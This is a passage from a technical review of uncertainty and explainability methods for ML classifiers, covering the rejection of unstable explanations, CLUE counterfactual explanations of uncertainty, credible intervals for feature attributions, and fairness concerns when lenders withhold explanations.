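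Rejecting inputs doubled the average correlation for evidential nearest neighbours but lowered it for the random forest, the only one of the three methods based on disagreement between models. A higher correlation wouldn't show that the rejected explanations were worse. Showing that would require comparing their instability with that of the rest, a comparison Zhu and colleagues don't report.

They support rejection itself with two examples. In the first, from a dataset on types of glass, the most uncertain test sample has unusual values for barium content and refractive index, the two features that SHAP ranked highest. They conclude that these features don't represent the sample well. But the explanation may still describe the model accurately, because the model could have relied on those unusual values. The second example is an MNIST image so unlike a normal digit that its counterfactual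 makes little sense.

The results for counterfactuals look stronger. With evidential nearest neighbours, the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and the distance to the counterfactual was between −0.45 and −0.89 on all ten datasets. Much of this correlation is built into the method, because the counterfactual is the nearest training example with a different class, and aleatoric uncertainty is high when the nearest neighbours belong to different classes. With the random forest, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to 0.30. A nearby counterfactual may also be unstable, since a small change to the input could replace it with another example.

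### Confidence as a guide to overall quality

People usually withhold explanations to avoid giving bad ones, and an explanation can be bad without being unstable. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for rejecting a prediction also identify poor explanations. They counted a KernelSHAP explanation as good only if it was in neither the least faithful 10% nor the least stable 10%, and it gave most features the importance experts would expect.

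One study measured how often a prediction with a good explanation was more confident than a prediction with a poor one. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.62 on synthetic breast cancer records, 0.58 on the Adult census data and only 0.24 on brain recordings from sleeping and waking people. On the brain recordings, confident predictions therefore tended to have worse explanations, so withholding the explanations of uncertain predictions would have made the remaining ones worse on average.

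They also asked people to judge explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot in football will lead to a goal. The study covered 1,050 shots and included 149 people after careless participants were excluded. Confidence scored 0.46, and similarity to the training data scored 0.39. A classifier trained on human ratings, together with measures of faithfulness and stability, scored 0.64, which is still far from reliable.

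Confidence here comes from a single model, so these results don't directly test disagreement between models. The ratings also measure plausibility more than stability. Even a perfect measure of stability would not be enough to decide which explanations to trust. When Stradiotti and colleagues rejected explanations of the brain recordings by measured stability alone, they scored only 0.57.

### Explaining the uncertainty instead

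Antorán and colleagues use ordinary attributions to explain confident predictions. For roughly the 20% most uncertain ones, where a filter would withhold the explanation, they instead use CLUE, which searches for a small change to the input that would make the prediction certain.

CLUE's second network turns a short code z into a realistic input $x(z)$. The search starts from the code of the original input $x_0$ and adjusts the code for up to 35 steps to minimise

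$$H\bigl(y\mid x(z)\bigr)+\lambda\,\|x(z)-x_0\|_1.$$

The first term is the classifier's uncertainty about the new input, and the second penalises departures from the original. The explanation is the set of differences between the two inputs. In tabular data, CLUE highlights a numerical feature only if it changed by at least 15 percentile points. In one MNIST example, CLUE corrected the malformed lower part of a digit, whereas following the uncertainty gradient produced what looks like noise.

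This gradient method also did worst in the CLUE user study, where participants were right 53% of the time with it and 82% with CLUE. Examples chosen by other people did about as well as random ones. Only ten participants tested each method, all of them graduate students in machine learning.

Explanations of uncertainty can also be unstable. Antorán and colleagues point out that the search can end in different places, and they start it from several slightly different codes to get several answers for one input. If the second network is too simple to reproduce unusual digits, it smooths them, and the explanation then includes changes unrelated to the classifier's uncertainty. CLUE also may not show what a rejected applicant wants to know, because it shows what would make the network certain, and the network might then be certain about rejecting the application.

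*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) requires, among other properties, that an explanation of uncertainty give no share to a feature the prediction doesn't depend on. This is reasonable for a single network but risky when the prediction is an ensemble's average. If two linear networks give a feature $x$ weights of 2 and −2, their average doesn't depend on $x$, but $x$ causes a prediction variance of $4x^2$, so an explanation of the uncertainty should include it.

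### Withholding explanations or showing error bars

The main argument for withholding an explanation when a prediction is uncertain is that the explanation may persuade users to accept an incorrect prediction. Stradiotti and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can have this effect, and uncertain predictions are more likely to be incorrect. Their own system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and passes the case to a person, which is safer than presenting an unexplained decision. Withholding also saves the computation needed to produce the explanation.

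But withholding explanations could affect some groups more than others. Antorán and colleagues note that a loan model's uncertainty can reveal groups that are under-represented in the training data, for example by age, gender or race. Under a variance threshold, members of these groups would more often be refused a loan without being told why. Their explanations may also be stable, as most of the withheld explanations were in the tabular experiments.

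Error bars would let everyone receive an explanation with a warning about its reliability. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) gives each feature a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the attribution with an estimated probability of 90%. The method can distinguish important features from unimportant ones when these intervals are narrow, but not when they are wide and overlap. On the German Credit and Adult datasets, the method's intervals were narrower than those of two earlier Bayesian versions of LIME.

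These intervals describe uncertainty from explaining one model with a limited number of altered inputs. More altered inputs would make them narrower, even if a retrained model would give a completely different explanation. Error bars that capture differences between models require explaining several models. Explaining 50 sampled networks with LIME takes 250,000 evaluations per input, compared with 5,000 for one network.

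Explaining even one model repeatedly can be slow. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one GPU to explain 9,000 credit records once with SHAP, or roughly ten seconds per record, and five runs took five times as long. They also warn that a standard deviation across runs isn't enough on its own to judge whether the variation is large enough to matter.

Separate error bars can also make a ranking look less certain than it is. A rejected applicant would find two overlapping bars less useful than a statement of the kind Laberge and colleagues propose, such as "income mattered more than debt in every model".

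One could combine the two approaches by computing error bars only where prediction variance is high. This would save computation but miss inputs on which networks make similar predictions but have different explanations, which happened often in the credit and insurance data of Brunet and colleagues. A lender could estimate the number of such cases by also comparing several networks' explanations for a random sample of the low-variance applications.
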